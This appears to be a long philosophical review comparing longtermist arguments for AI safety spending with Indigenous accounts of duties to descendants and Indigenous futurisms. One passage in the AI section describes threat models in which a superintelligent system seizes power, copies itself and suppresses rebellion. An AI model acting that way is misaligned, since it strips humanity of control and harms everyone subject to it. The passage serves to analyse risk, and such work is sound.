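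Greaves and MacAskill estimate the size of the future using six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry. Each multiplies a duration by the number of lives that civilisation could support in a century.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
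| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The largest scenarios dominate any average over these rows. Someone who gives biological humans a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way must expect at least 10³² future people, whatever probabilities she gives the other scenarios. Pessimism has much less effect, since a 50 per cent chance that humanity has no future only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴, which a one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario would produce by itself. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" one of 10¹⁴, which rules out digital minds and space settlement.

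### Why the argument leads to AI

A large future gives us reason to act only if present actions can affect it. Most effects fade, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that for many decisions the near future matters more. They look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions of the world that tend to last extremely long once they begin. Extinction is the clearest case. If an action makes a good persistent state more likely than a bad one, its effects last as long as the state does.

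They then compare several ways of spending $100. Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save one life from malaria for about $4,000. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent in value, for each estimate of the future population.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
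| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets, near-term benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness are both less cost-effective than bednets, while AI safety is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets. Among these examples, then, only AI safety supports strong longtermism for a reader who rules out digital minds and any settlement of space, even within the Solar System.

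Unfortunately, the AI row also has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Experts tended to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and they cut this to 0.1 per cent to be cautious. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen:

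Reduction in risk from $1 billion: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵
Reduction in risk from $100: 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻¹²
Lives on the restricted estimate: 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴ = 100

They cite no study for the 1 per cent. The figure could be nearly 4,000 times too high before bednets became an equally good option. That margin is wide, but nobody knows how wrong a guess of this kind might be.

The figures also reflect 2021 funding levels. Greaves and MacAskill call the neglect of AI safety "crucial" to their argument and note that the one major foundation focused on the subject spent under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already devoted a tenth of its output to the long-term future. Spending has risen since 2021 but remains far below that level.

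Longtermists have a second reason to focus on AI, which does not depend on these estimates. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways AI could create a bad persistent state. A superintelligent system, meaning one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, might seize power in pursuit of its own aims. Alternatively, an authoritarian leader might use such a system to conquer the world and then leave the system in charge, with his goals built in. In either case, the system could copy itself, suppress any rebellion and last as long as civilisation.

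In these scenarios, unlike in extinction, a very large population may exist whatever we do, and our choices affect how well its members live. The case for preventing a permanent AI tyranny therefore doesn't require the disputed view that adding happy people makes the universe better. The utilitarian Bostrom describes, who cares only about people who will exist anyway, could have a strong reason to prevent such a tyranny. Even someone who thinks the future will contain more misery than happiness has a reason to make it less bad.

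### The intelligence explosion and a longer list of dangers

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects the "all or nothing" view, held by many people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, if developers fail to align the AI, humanity permanently loses control, and if they succeed, the AI solves the remaining problems.

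They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humans'. After allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they think a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would be enough. They conservatively project a ten-billion-fold increase once AI reaches human parity. This projection extends trends beyond what anyone has observed, though the gap between the two figures leaves a lot of room for error.

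Human deliberation would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. In an accelerated decade of our own, governments would face new weapons, claims to resources in space, questions about the rights of digital beings, and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence takes over. An aligned AI could help with some of these problems, but others would arrive before it did or would need agreements that people can reach only while power is still widely shared.

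This brings longtermism closer to ordinary politics. MacAskill and Moorhouse's recommendations include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, making the leaders of AI companies accountable, and designing institutions early for problems that don't yet exist. Many of these measures would benefit people who are already alive, so the case for them depends less on a vast future population. They are also much harder to assess by the earlier method, because nobody can say how many lives would be saved by spending $100 on institutional design.

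### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Suppose a government can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the certain option. But it will almost certainly fail, and the thousand people will then die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it implies that we should take gambles of this kind whenever the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill present this example themselves, and regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

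One of Greaves and MacAskill's replies is that the alternatives to fanaticism may be worse. They cite a sequence of gambles devised by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which begins with a guaranteed benefit. At each step, the probability of winning falls very slightly and the prize becomes much larger. Someone who accepts every step ends up with the fanatical gamble, while anyone who stops must turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. Stopping seems unreasonable too, but that hardly shows that fanaticism is the lesser fault. Greaves and MacAskill say that research on alternatives is at an early stage.

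They also reply that the probabilities are not especially small. People wear helmets to reduce a risk of death of about one in a million for every 35 miles cycled. A society that spent $1 billion on AI safety would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They concede that for one donor who gives $10,000, the chance may be nearer one in ten billion, and common sense is little help in judging odds that small.

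The helmet comparison applies to the chance that the spending succeeds. Estimates of the size of the future can also depend on small probabilities, since a remote possibility of settling the galaxy may account for nearly all the expected value. Greaves and MacAskill would deny that this possibility is remote, and ask whether the reader would be as surprised by a spacefaring civilisation as by winning the lottery. A regulator who remains doubtful can use the restricted estimate instead. AI safety still does well on that estimate, so the fanaticism objection is weaker against the case for AI safety than against longtermism in general.

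### Ignorance of remote effects

A shopping trip can delay a stranger by a few seconds, change which child the stranger later conceives, and so alter the population centuries from now. Nobody can predict whether such changes will be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in everyday choices these effects cancel out in expectation, because good ones are no more likely than bad ones. They say AI safety is different because its funders intend a particular result, and it would be too pessimistic to think they are no more likely to achieve it than to make things worse. This is probably right, but safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed its spread. Funders therefore need evidence that the good effects outweigh the bad.

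Considerations that nobody has thought of yet are harder to deal with. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would have known nothing of the benefits of modern science and might have tried to help the far future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be in a similar position. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a decision can be rational given what a person knows, and that a calculation can include a catch-all for possibilities nobody has considered. But a medieval longtermist could have said the same, and could have reasoned faultlessly and still killed people. This seems a good reason to prefer policies that later generations can undo.

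A related complaint is that the numbers are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill work out what a sceptic would have to believe to favour bednets. If the future held 10¹⁴ people, the risk of an AI catastrophe were 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removed only 0.001 per cent of that risk, then $100 spent on reducing it would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same sum spent on bednets. They find this combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the matter is contentious.

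They also point out that a society unsure how to help the far future can pay for research, or invest its money until a better opportunity appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and two centuries later the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. To refute strong longtermism, a critic would also have to show that waiting and learning are useless, which would be difficult. But MacAskill's later work with Moorhouse gives a reason not to wait: some chances to influence AI may disappear within years.

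### Thorstad on cumulative and background risk

David Thorstad, who edited *Essays on Longtermism* with Greaves and Jacob Barrett, argues that longtermists have inflated the value of reducing existential risk. Part of his case concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point over a long period. With a billion people alive at a time, Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives would span about a billion years. To have even a millionth of a percentage point's chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk in each century below about 1 in 540,000 for 10 million centuries. So an improvement in the odds that looks trivial may be extremely hard to achieve.

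The objection from background risk concerns the dangers that remain after we have dealt with the present one. A simple model shows why they matter. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is the same in every century. If that risk is *r*, a civilisation that survives the present century will last for 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. An action that lowers this century's risk by an amount *d* then saves:

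*d* × lives per century ÷ *r*

If the risk is 10 per cent per century and each century has 10¹⁰ lives, survival now brings an expected ten centuries and 10¹¹ lives, a thousandth of the restricted estimate. The value of $100 spent on AI safety falls from 100 lives to 0.1, only four times the figure for bednets. At a risk of 40 per cent, the two are equal. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain just one century's worth of lives, because the later risks would remain. Pessimism about catastrophe therefore weakens the case for longtermism if the danger is permanent, although people usually take it to strengthen that case.

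Longtermists can answer that humanity may be passing through an unusually risky period, after which settlements on other planets or a well-designed AI would make extinction very unlikely. Even if the probability that humanity will become safe enough to last a million years is only 1 per cent, on the restricted estimate $100 spent on AI safety is worth at least one life, or 40 times the benefit of spending it on bednets.

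The answer is coherent, but it makes the argument depend on a prediction. To last a million years on average, humanity would have to reduce its risk to about 0.01 per cent a century and keep it there, and there is very little evidence about whether any civilisation can do so. Thorstad's objection mainly weakens the claim that the far future should outweigh everything else. The case for preventing an AI catastrophe this century largely survives, because such a catastrophe would be terrible for people now alive.

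### Whose values the argument represents

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who have both worked on existential risk, made a different criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that what they call the techno-utopian approach has dominated the field. It combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism, the hope that technology will greatly enhance human beings. Few people hold all three views, and those who do are not representative of the humanity whose future they discuss.

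Cremer and Kemp think these values have affected the field's definitions. If an existential catastrophe includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential, someone has to define that potential. A peaceful society that chose to remain on Earth might count as a catastrophe to a person who hoped for 10³⁶ lives. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) classes the annihilation of "several Indian nations" as a local risk, a classification other critics have attacked. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how humanity might die out separately from theories about the ideal future, and they want a wider public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

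Longtermists reply that concern for the future does not require utilitarianism. This is plainly true of the mild version, since a Haudenosaunee chief can have a duty to the unborn without adding up anyone's welfare. Greaves and MacAskill also defend the strong version on wider grounds. Aversion to risk strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes, and a moral theory that recognises rights and personal freedoms must still give weight to very large consequences. They argue that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are enormous, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious moral constraint stands in the way.

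That covers a good range of academic theories, but Cremer and Kemp also asked who gets to decide, and agreement among moral philosophers can't settle that. The philosophers don't all agree, either. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, rejects the principle that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He also appeals to the non-identity problem, which arises because our choices affect which people are born. A person who owes her existence to a policy can't easily complain that it made her worse off, so the possibility of a better future may not give us a duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill respond that climate policy also changes who is born, yet governments clearly have a duty to limit climate change. The response is persuasive but limited, because a government could have that duty for reasons other than the total welfare of future people.

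Greaves and MacAskill's condition about moral constraints also matters for policy. They deny that strong longtermism justifies atrocities, and say that France could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. The condition is easy to meet when a donor chooses between charities or a graduate chooses a career. But a government that licenses an AI system or takes land for a data centre may have to override someone's rights to get the best long-run prospects, and their argument does not cover that case.

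## Relational accountability as a ground for duties to descendants

Greaves and MacAskill derive duties to the future from total welfare, but many ordinary duties come from promises and relationships. A woman who promises a dying friend that she will look after his son owes that boy something she does not owe other children, even if the same time and money would do more good for two children in another city. Facts about welfare help her decide how to carry out the duty, but they do not create it. Indigenous writers who base duties to descendants on kinship appeal to a similar kind of reason, but they extend it to the dead, the unborn, rivers, and forests.

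Relational accountability is the idea that a person answers to the particular people, places and other beings with whom they are in relation. Shawn Wilson, an Opaskwayak Cree scholar from northern Manitoba, applies this idea to academic research in *Research Is Ceremony*, which describes an approach that Indigenous scholars in Canada and Australia share. He holds that relationships make up Indigenous reality rather than merely shape it. Researchers must therefore remain accountable to their relationships when they choose a topic, collect and analyse data, and present the results.

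Suppose a biologist wants to study a lake where a Cree community fishes. A university ethics committee would usually ask whether the people she interviews have consented and whether the study could harm them. On Wilson's account, she would also have to ask whether the community has any use for the study, whether her analysis distorts what people told her, and what she still owes them after she publishes. A large benefit to science would not cancel these obligations. The idea has also had some influence on publishing. An edition of the *Canadian Journal of Native Education* gave preference to articles written from within an Indigenous paradigm, and its editors invited Wilson to explain what that involved in a guest editorial, *What is an Indigenist Research Paradigm?*

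But the people in the biologist's study can complain or refuse to work with her again, while descendants can do neither. Anyone who bases a duty to descendants on a relationship must first explain how the living can have a relationship with people who do not yet exist.

### Whakapapa and Watene's practical themes

Watene, who belongs to the Māori communities of Ngāti Manu, Te Hikutu and Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei and to Tonga, explains relational accountability through whakapapa, the layered genealogy that connects people, land and ancestors. These connections appear in everyday language. The Māori word *whenua* means both land and placenta, and a question used to ask who a stranger is can literally mean "who are your waters?" The answer places the stranger among rivers, mountains and generations of people. Whakapapa also records separations, so it shows both that two people are related and how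 distantly.

According to a well-known Pacific saying, people walk backwards into the future. They can see the past in front of them but not the future behind them. Watene uses this image to support her claim that each generation depends on the next to carry its hopes forward. People who face their ancestors also see old injustices that still damage relations among the living, so they have to face one another and begin to repair those relations. Because they are descendants, they already know the relationship that future people will have with them.

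This plausibly explains why people feel such a duty, though it may not persuade someone whose ancestors were slave traders and who has no wish to fulfil their hopes. Watene would probably answer that an inheritance includes what needs repair. She describes each generation as both a custodian of its ancestors' hopes and an agent of change.

Māori put the duty into practice through *kaitiakitanga*, often translated as guardianship. For example, communities that fished a stretch of coast closed it temporarily when they saw that a species needed to recover. One of three practical themes Watene draws from such practices is that governments should empower local communities and learn from them. She wants policy to focus on what people are able to do, individually and together, and to be based on fair partnerships.

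Watene then argues that we should rethink our responsibilities. For a long time, she says, people treated generations as separate and assumed that what was good for the living would be good for their successors. She compares this to describing the South Pacific as "islands in a sea". The Tongan writer Epeli Hau'ofa preferred "a sea of islands", which draws attention to the water that connects the islands. Watene puts restoring relations with nature first, and expects this to require temporary worldwide restrictions modelled on the rāhui, legal protection for natural entities, limits on consumption and production, and sometimes a new constitution.

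The remaining theme is innovation. Polynesian voyagers brought knowledge to Aotearoa New Zealand and had to adapt it to a very different environment. Watene wants institutions that are stable but can adapt in the same way, and she advises policy-makers to look for solutions in the past as well as the future.

Under these proposals, a worldwide restriction might override some of the local communities that Watene wants to empower. She sensibly says that governments should design such measures with those communities, but she does not say what should happen if some of them refuse.

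### Telling time by relationships

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte thinks that how people measure time affects whether they notice their responsibilities. His *Time as Kinship* (2021) contrasts linear time, which people count in identical units such as years, with kinship time, which they tell by the state of their relationships. By kinship he means bonds of mutual care and guardianship, whether or not the parties share ancestors. These bonds can connect anyone within a society and can extend to diplomacy between societies. Some Indigenous thinkers have asked whether kinship could include AI systems.

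Whyte judges these bonds by qualities such as reciprocity, consent, trust, transparency and confidentiality. He gives the example of an employee working towards promotion. If she has good mentors, promotion feels close and she can cope with a setback on the way. If nobody at work supports her, promotion seems remote, even though it might be the same number of months away, and one bad review can feel like a catastrophe.

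Whyte takes another example from research by Samantha Chisholm Hatfield and her colleagues in the Pacific Northwest. Oscar Hatfield, a Siletz elder, recalled that people did not start hunting eels in spring until they saw carpenter ants grow wings and fly off to found new colonies. The ants have no direct biological connection to the eels' spawning. Such signs matter to Whyte because they brought people together for a harvest in which they depended on one another. Oscar Hatfield said that the weather had changed too much for anyone to rely on the signs. When signs fail, people have a reason to meet and work out which responsibilities to revise.

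Linear time, by contrast, can make people feel that they are running out of time to address climate change. Whyte thinks governments and companies with a deadline for cutting emissions fall back on familiar responses without taking time to ask whether they are good ones, a pattern related to what he elsewhere calls crisis epistemology. The developers of the Mareña Renovables wind farm, on the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico, planned to prevent 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some Indigenous residents objected that the project would desecrate their land and exploit them economically, that they had faced threats when they raised concerns, and that nobody had properly consulted them. The project ended in 2018, largely because its backers had neglected Indigenous rights, including the right to free, prior and informed consent. Whyte concludes that a plan is not a climate solution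 if its planners choose the technology first and ask about consent later.

In this case, haste did not even achieve its purpose. But the isthmus has many hundreds of other turbines, and Whyte describes similar complaints about wind development across the region. Ignoring consent evidently does not always stop a project, so Whyte's argument has to rest on the wrong done to the residents, whether or not the turbines get built.

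Whyte also accepts that trust takes time, especially after generations of oppression. He insists that people who tell time by kinship are just as determined to limit climate change, and that they see repairing relationships as urgent. That urgency may not be enough if repair takes 50 years and emissions have to fall within 20. Dates can also protect the weaker party, since a small nation can hold a large one to a treaty deadline. Kinship time therefore seems more useful alongside the calendar than as a replacement for it.

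### Winter on rivers, property and liberal theory

Whyte's residents could at least object on their own behalf, but *The Paralysis of Intergenerational Justice* (Winter, 2017) concerns subjects that liberal courts and theories do not easily recognise. Winter, who has Māori and European ancestors, wrote it as a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney. She argues that liberal theories usually take the individual human as the unit of justice, treat land as property and picture time as a line running forward from the present, while Māori and Aboriginal philosophies start from communities, places and a past that remains part of the present. She warns that this contrast is crude, since real views lie between the extremes.

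One of her cases is an Australian plan to put radioactive waste at Muckaty Station, on the Warumungu people's country. In Aboriginal English, "country" means land as a living being and a source of law, to which its people have obligations. The Warumungu defeated the plan, but they had to argue in terms of human rights because the court could not treat country as a party with its own interests. The government then nominated a site in South Australia, where the Adnyamathanha people faced much the same fight.

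New Zealand went further in 2014, when an Act made Te Urewera, a region of forested ranges, a legal person. A 2017 settlement did the same for Te Awa Tupua, the Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea. Human guardians speak for each. Māori hold one of the two guardian positions for the river. They made up half of Te Urewera's board for its first three years and two-thirds after that. Board members must act in Te Urewera's interests, even against the wishes of whoever appointed them. Winter argues that guardians should try to think as the river or the forest would, on a timescale that includes its whole past and future.

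She contrasts this with cost-benefit analysis, in which officials commonly discount later costs and so make generations compete for resources. The rates she cites are 5 per cent a year for Bjørn Lomborg, 4 per cent for William Nordhaus (a figure he later called much too high) and 0.1 per cent for Nicholas Stern. Damage of $1 million a century from now would then count today as:

At 5 per cent: $1,000,000 ÷ 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $7,600
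At 4 per cent: $1,000,000 ÷ 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ $19,800
At 0.1 per cent: $1,000,000 ÷ 1.001¹⁰⁰ ≈ $905,000

The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because Stern's figure covers only the chance of extinction and leaves out a separate allowance for people becoming richer. Still, Greaves and MacAskill share Winter's complaint. They would respond by adding up the undiscounted welfare of future people, while she wants guardians to protect a river for its own sake.

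*Overcoming the Challenges of Implementing Intergenerational Climate Equity* (2024), a paper from Victoria University of Wellington, makes a similar argument about international law. It blames an overreliance on Western legal concepts for the lack of enforceable protection for future generations, even though the Paris Agreement acknowledges fairness between generations. That is probably only part of the explanation, because governments have obvious reasons to avoid enforceable duties. Legal personhood is itself a Western device, long used for companies and ships, so the New Zealand settlements suggest that liberal law can adapt further than Winter's argument implies, at least after decades of Māori pressure.

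### Ngāi Tahu and the "eternal present"

A duty to remote descendants can become an excuse for delay. Scobie, Norris and Willson (2024), in *Intergenerational accountability in the times of just transitions*, examine this danger through interviews and documents from Ngāi Tahu, a large Māori kin group in the South Island of New Zealand. They found that the hopes of ancestors and the obligations to descendants merge in an "eternal present" into a single obligation to act now. On this view, a person who puts off restoring a polluted river is already failing both her grandparents and her grandchildren.

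Scobie and colleagues call the danger "the trap of long-termism". This criticism applies more to the longtermist proposal to invest money and wait than to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want governments to prepare early for advanced AI.

The study also shows that this principle is hard to live by, because commercial "best practice" and the colonial state both limit what Ngāi Tahu can do. Scobie explains in *Intergenerational Indigenous accountability, and how to protect taonga* that accountability within the group traditionally depended on whakapapa and on *mana*, or authority, and that the loss of its lands disrupted this system. Scobie and colleagues therefore regard self-determination as closely tied to any fair transition away from fossil fuels. Their evidence comes from interviews in one community, and interviews show what people believe they owe better than they show whether rivers get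 cleaner. Ngāi Tahu states its purpose with the saying "for us and our children after us" and calls on its members to look beyond short-term agendas. It had a vision for 2025 and now has one for 2050, so the idea of an eternal present is evidently compatible with setting target dates.

### Strangers and very distant people

If duties come from relationships, people appear to have no duties to those with whom they have no relationship. The Great Law required chiefs to keep in view the unborn of their own nation. Whakapapa, as Watene describes it, is much wider and includes everything that now exists. But if everyone is a relative, kinship can't explain why a mother owes more to her daughter than to a stranger. Whyte's examples suggest that kinship requires trust and reciprocity, which would exclude most of humanity.

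The best reply relies on the separations that whakapapa records. Duties can vary with distance, so a person owes care to close relatives and at least restraint and honest dealing to strangers. Whyte adds a duty to establish relationships where they are missing. A wind company that arrives on the isthmus affects the people who live there, and it cannot escape its obligations by remaining a stranger to them. This reply works well for strangers one might harm, but less well for a famine victim in a country one has no dealings with. To cover her, the account probably needs a general duty to help people in need.

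Distance in time seems easier to bridge. The Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice's *Intergenerational Solidarity* points out that most of us will meet someone from the future, such as a grandchild. That grandchild will care about her own grandchildren, and anyone who cares about her has some reason to care about them too. At 25 years per generation, a chain of these relationships covers 1,000 years in 40 generations.

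The chain of accountability between generations looks weak when a danger skips some of them. If a container of nuclear waste were certain to stay sealed for 1,000 years and then leak, nobody in the first 39 generations would fall ill. The Warumungu case suggests an answer, because the land itself is one of the relatives. Burying the waste changes people's relationship with the land immediately, and every later generation inherits a place it must guard or avoid.

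A longtermist will object that none of this makes the duty grow with the number of people, when a catastrophe that prevents 10¹⁴ lives is surely far worse than one that prevents a thousandth as many. Someone who believes in relational duties can still consider numbers in some cases, and should rescue five cousins before one if all are equally close to her. She can also regard human extinction as a terrible betrayal of ancestors and of every living relative. But she has no relationship with people who would never exist, and need not accept that their possible numbers outweigh what she owes to those who do. Whether this limit on the duty is a strength or a defect depends largely on what one already thinks about Greaves and MacAskill's totals.

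### The non-identity problem

Winter's father, an engineer who read the news on the radio in his spare time, was working at the station one night when her mother happened to play the piano there. If he had stayed at home, Winter would never have been born. Such accidents give rise to the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit described in 1984 and Mogensen raises against longtermists.

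Suppose a government allows heavy pollution when it could have imposed strict controls. Its choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After two centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under the strict policy. The pollution makes their lives harder, though still worth living. The argument then runs:

1. These people would not have existed under the strict policy.
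2. The lax policy has therefore not made any of them worse off than they would have been.
3. A policy wrongs people only if it makes them worse off.
4. The lax policy therefore wrongs none of them.

Parfit did not accept that the pollution was harmless, and he looked for a principle that could compare futures with different people in them. Longtermists who add up welfare already have one, because the polluted future contains less welfare than a clean future with the same number of people, whoever they are. Winter treats Parfit mainly as a representative of Western individualism, which is a little unfair. His problem is also a threat to her own position, since a relationship seems to require particular people on both sides.

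Winter replies that the lax policy harms the Whanganui River and its *iwi*, or tribe. They will be the same river and the same tribe in 200 years, whichever people live beside the river. Pollution makes both worse off than they would have been, so the policy wrongs someone even if step 3 is true. This is a good answer for rivers and peoples, but it protects individual descendants only indirectly. If pollution makes them ill, the tribe can complain that it was wronged, but its members can't make that complaint for themselves.

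Her very long timescale could also make a guardian too lenient. She observes that the volcano where the river rises began erupting about a million years ago, and that the river constantly carries away old rock and deposits it elsewhere. A guardian who thinks only on the river's timescale might see even severe pollution as a passing disturbance.

It seems better to reject step 3 and treat guardianship as a role. A headteacher who knowingly hires an incompetent teacher for next year's class fails the children who turn up, although she does not yet know who they will be. She would fail them even if her decision had somehow affected which children were born. Likewise, a guardian who lets a river become polluted fails whoever later depends on it.

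Winter also discusses Edward Page's theory that living people owe it to their ancestors, in return for what they inherited, to pass on an environment at least as good. The ancestors' identities are fixed, so the duty is owed to particular people. But people who inherited ruined land would owe little under this theory, and Māori guardians often do much more. Huhana Smith, whom Winter interviewed, works with her kin group to restore dunes, swamps and waterways that dairy farming has degraded. Her role as a guardian explains her duty better than a debt does. A liberal could also accept this explanation, which makes it more persuasive but less distinctively Indigenous.

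### When relations conflict

Radioactive waste has to go somewhere, and both the Warumungu and the Adnyamathanha had good reason to refuse it. Relational accountability gives each people a strong claim but does not rank the two claims. An official who adds up welfare could compare the two sites and choose one, but only by assigning a value to losses that both peoples might consider impossible to compensate.

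It does, however, put other questions first: who produced the waste, who benefited from it, and whether any community has freely agreed to take it. Those who benefited have the first responsibility, and they should look for a willing host before they consider imposing the waste on anyone. This will settle some disputes, but if every community refuses, somebody must still decide, and the community made to take the waste will have a legitimate grievance even if the decision was the best available.

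Conflicts within a community are harder, because those in power may decide who counts as a relative, as in the disenrolments that Wilkins criticises. Whyte's qualities are a partial check, since a leader who claims to act for the family without its consent or trust lacks much of what makes kinship binding. *Grounded accountability and Indigenous self-determination*, an earlier study of Ngāi Tahu, emphasises organisations that build on their members' values and keep engaging with those members. This gives a dissenting branch of the family repeated chances to be heard, but does not guarantee that its view will prevail.

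Descendants cannot take part in today's decisions, so the living have to guess what they would want. Ngāi Tahu's vision for 2050 offers one way to reduce the guesswork. Brankin's *Tū mata mua, ora mata muri* describes the vision's aim as giving later generations more choice in the lives they lead. That aim is a reason to prefer the reversible option when two relationships conflict and neither clearly comes first. A community that closes a forest by mistake can reopen it, but its descendants can't easily undo a nuclear waste site.

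## Indigenous futurisms and the claim that the world has already ended

Ngāi Tahu look ahead to 2050 in a planning document. Other Indigenous people imagine the future in novels and films, many of which begin after a catastrophe, often one like those the writer's own people have already lived through. Several scholars have used this idea to criticise writing on human extinction, including Bostrom's. They object to treating the end of the world as unprecedented, when colonisation ended the worlds of many peoples.

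### Dillon's anthology and its categories

Grace Dillon, an Anishinaabe critic at Portland State University, named the field of Indigenous futurisms. Her *Walking the Clouds* (2012) was the first anthology of Indigenous science fiction, with stories by Native American, First Nations, Aboriginal Australian and Māori writers. In a passage from the book quoted by PopMatters, she defines all Indigenous futurisms as narratives of *biskaabiiyang*, an Anishinaabe word for "returning to ourselves". In this process, people work out how colonisation has affected them personally, discard the emotional burden and recover ancestral traditions. A story can meet this definition without advanced technology or a setting in the distant future.

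*Taking the Fiction Out of Science Fiction* (Dillon and Neves, 2021) discusses the five kinds of story in the anthology. In Native slipstream, past, present and future flow together. Contact stories have a political edge that most science fiction about aliens lacks, because Indigenous peoples have met invaders before. Other stories describe a return or draw on Indigenous science, which includes knowledge of how to live sustainably in a particular place.

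The remaining category is Native apocalypse, and Dillon's example is Waubgeshig Rice's *Moon of the Crusted Snow* (2018). An Indigenous community suddenly loses its electricity and all contact with the outside world. To survive, its members go back to an old protocol under which anyone who kills a moose or caribou shares the meat, starting with the elders. Dillon finds hope in this, because people who have lived through one collapse may know how to cooperate in another.

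Some Indigenous thinkers do not want the futurist label. The group Indigenous Action published an "Indigenous Anti-Futurist Manifesto" in March 2020, which the Tishman Center's *Is The World Ending?* lists among its sources. Dillon's interviewer, the artist Pedro Neves Marques, reports some distrust in Brazil of the idea of the future, because colonisers justified so much in its name. Chipato and Chandler warn that hopeful Indigenous and Black visions of the future can repeat the modern ways of governing and assimilating people that they try to leave behind.

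### How *The Marrow Thieves* reasons about the future

Cherie Dimaline, a Métis novelist, sets *The Marrow Thieves* (2017) about forty years from now. Rising seas and disease have killed half the population after a decade of wars over fresh water. The surviving settlers can no longer dream, and this drives them mad. Indigenous people still can, and the Canadian state decides their bone marrow contains the cure. It sends Recruiters to capture them and hold them in a new version of the residential schools, where Canada once tried to strip Indigenous children of their languages and cultures. The narrator, a Métis teenager called French, flees north with a small band from several nations.

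French's companions use what has happened before to work out what may happen to them. Childers and Menendez (2022) show in *Apocalypse When?* how Dimaline builds this habit into two kinds of storytelling. Every night an elder named Miigwan tells part of "Story", a history that connects the old residential schools to the new ones. He recalls that when water ran short, settlers first asked Indigenous people for guidance and then looked for ways to take what they had, which teaches his listeners to be wary of the next request for help.

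"Coming-to stories" are each person's account of how they reached the group. A girl called Wab keeps hers to herself until she sees a man who once abused her, and then tells it because the others need the warning. He later betrays the group. The young people can also dispute what they hear, as Rose does when she openly rebels against the way Miigwan tells Story.

In another scene, French is hunting and comes across a moose. The group could not carry all the meat before it rotted, so at least half would go to waste. He lets the animal go, although his friends may go hungry. Someone comparing expected benefits would probably have shot it, since half a moose is still a lot of food. French instead follows what Miigwan has taught him about hunting and waste, and he thinks of the moose as a survivor like himself. His decision is hard to justify as prudence, since the group may never see the moose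 again, but it makes sense as an obligation to the animal.

A government that considered only the number of lives saved might approve of the marrow programme if it cured enough people. Greaves and MacAskill would reject it, since they deny that longtermism justifies atrocities. Dimaline's government does not even count lives equally, because its cure is mainly for wealthy white people. Dimaline invented the plot, so it is not evidence of what Canada will do. But it points to a precedent that a forecaster might overlook, which is that states have responded to scarcity by taking from people they had already put under their control.

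### Whyte on living in an ancestor's dystopia

Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), applies similar reasoning to climate change. Novels and news reports often describe it as a fall from stability into crisis. Their audiences dread ruined ecosystems, vanished species, economic crashes, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures, all of which colonisation has already brought to Indigenous peoples. In the nineteenth century, the United States moved some of the Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to live in a different climate without many of the plants and animals they knew. Losing access to a species can be comparable, for a people, to its extinction.

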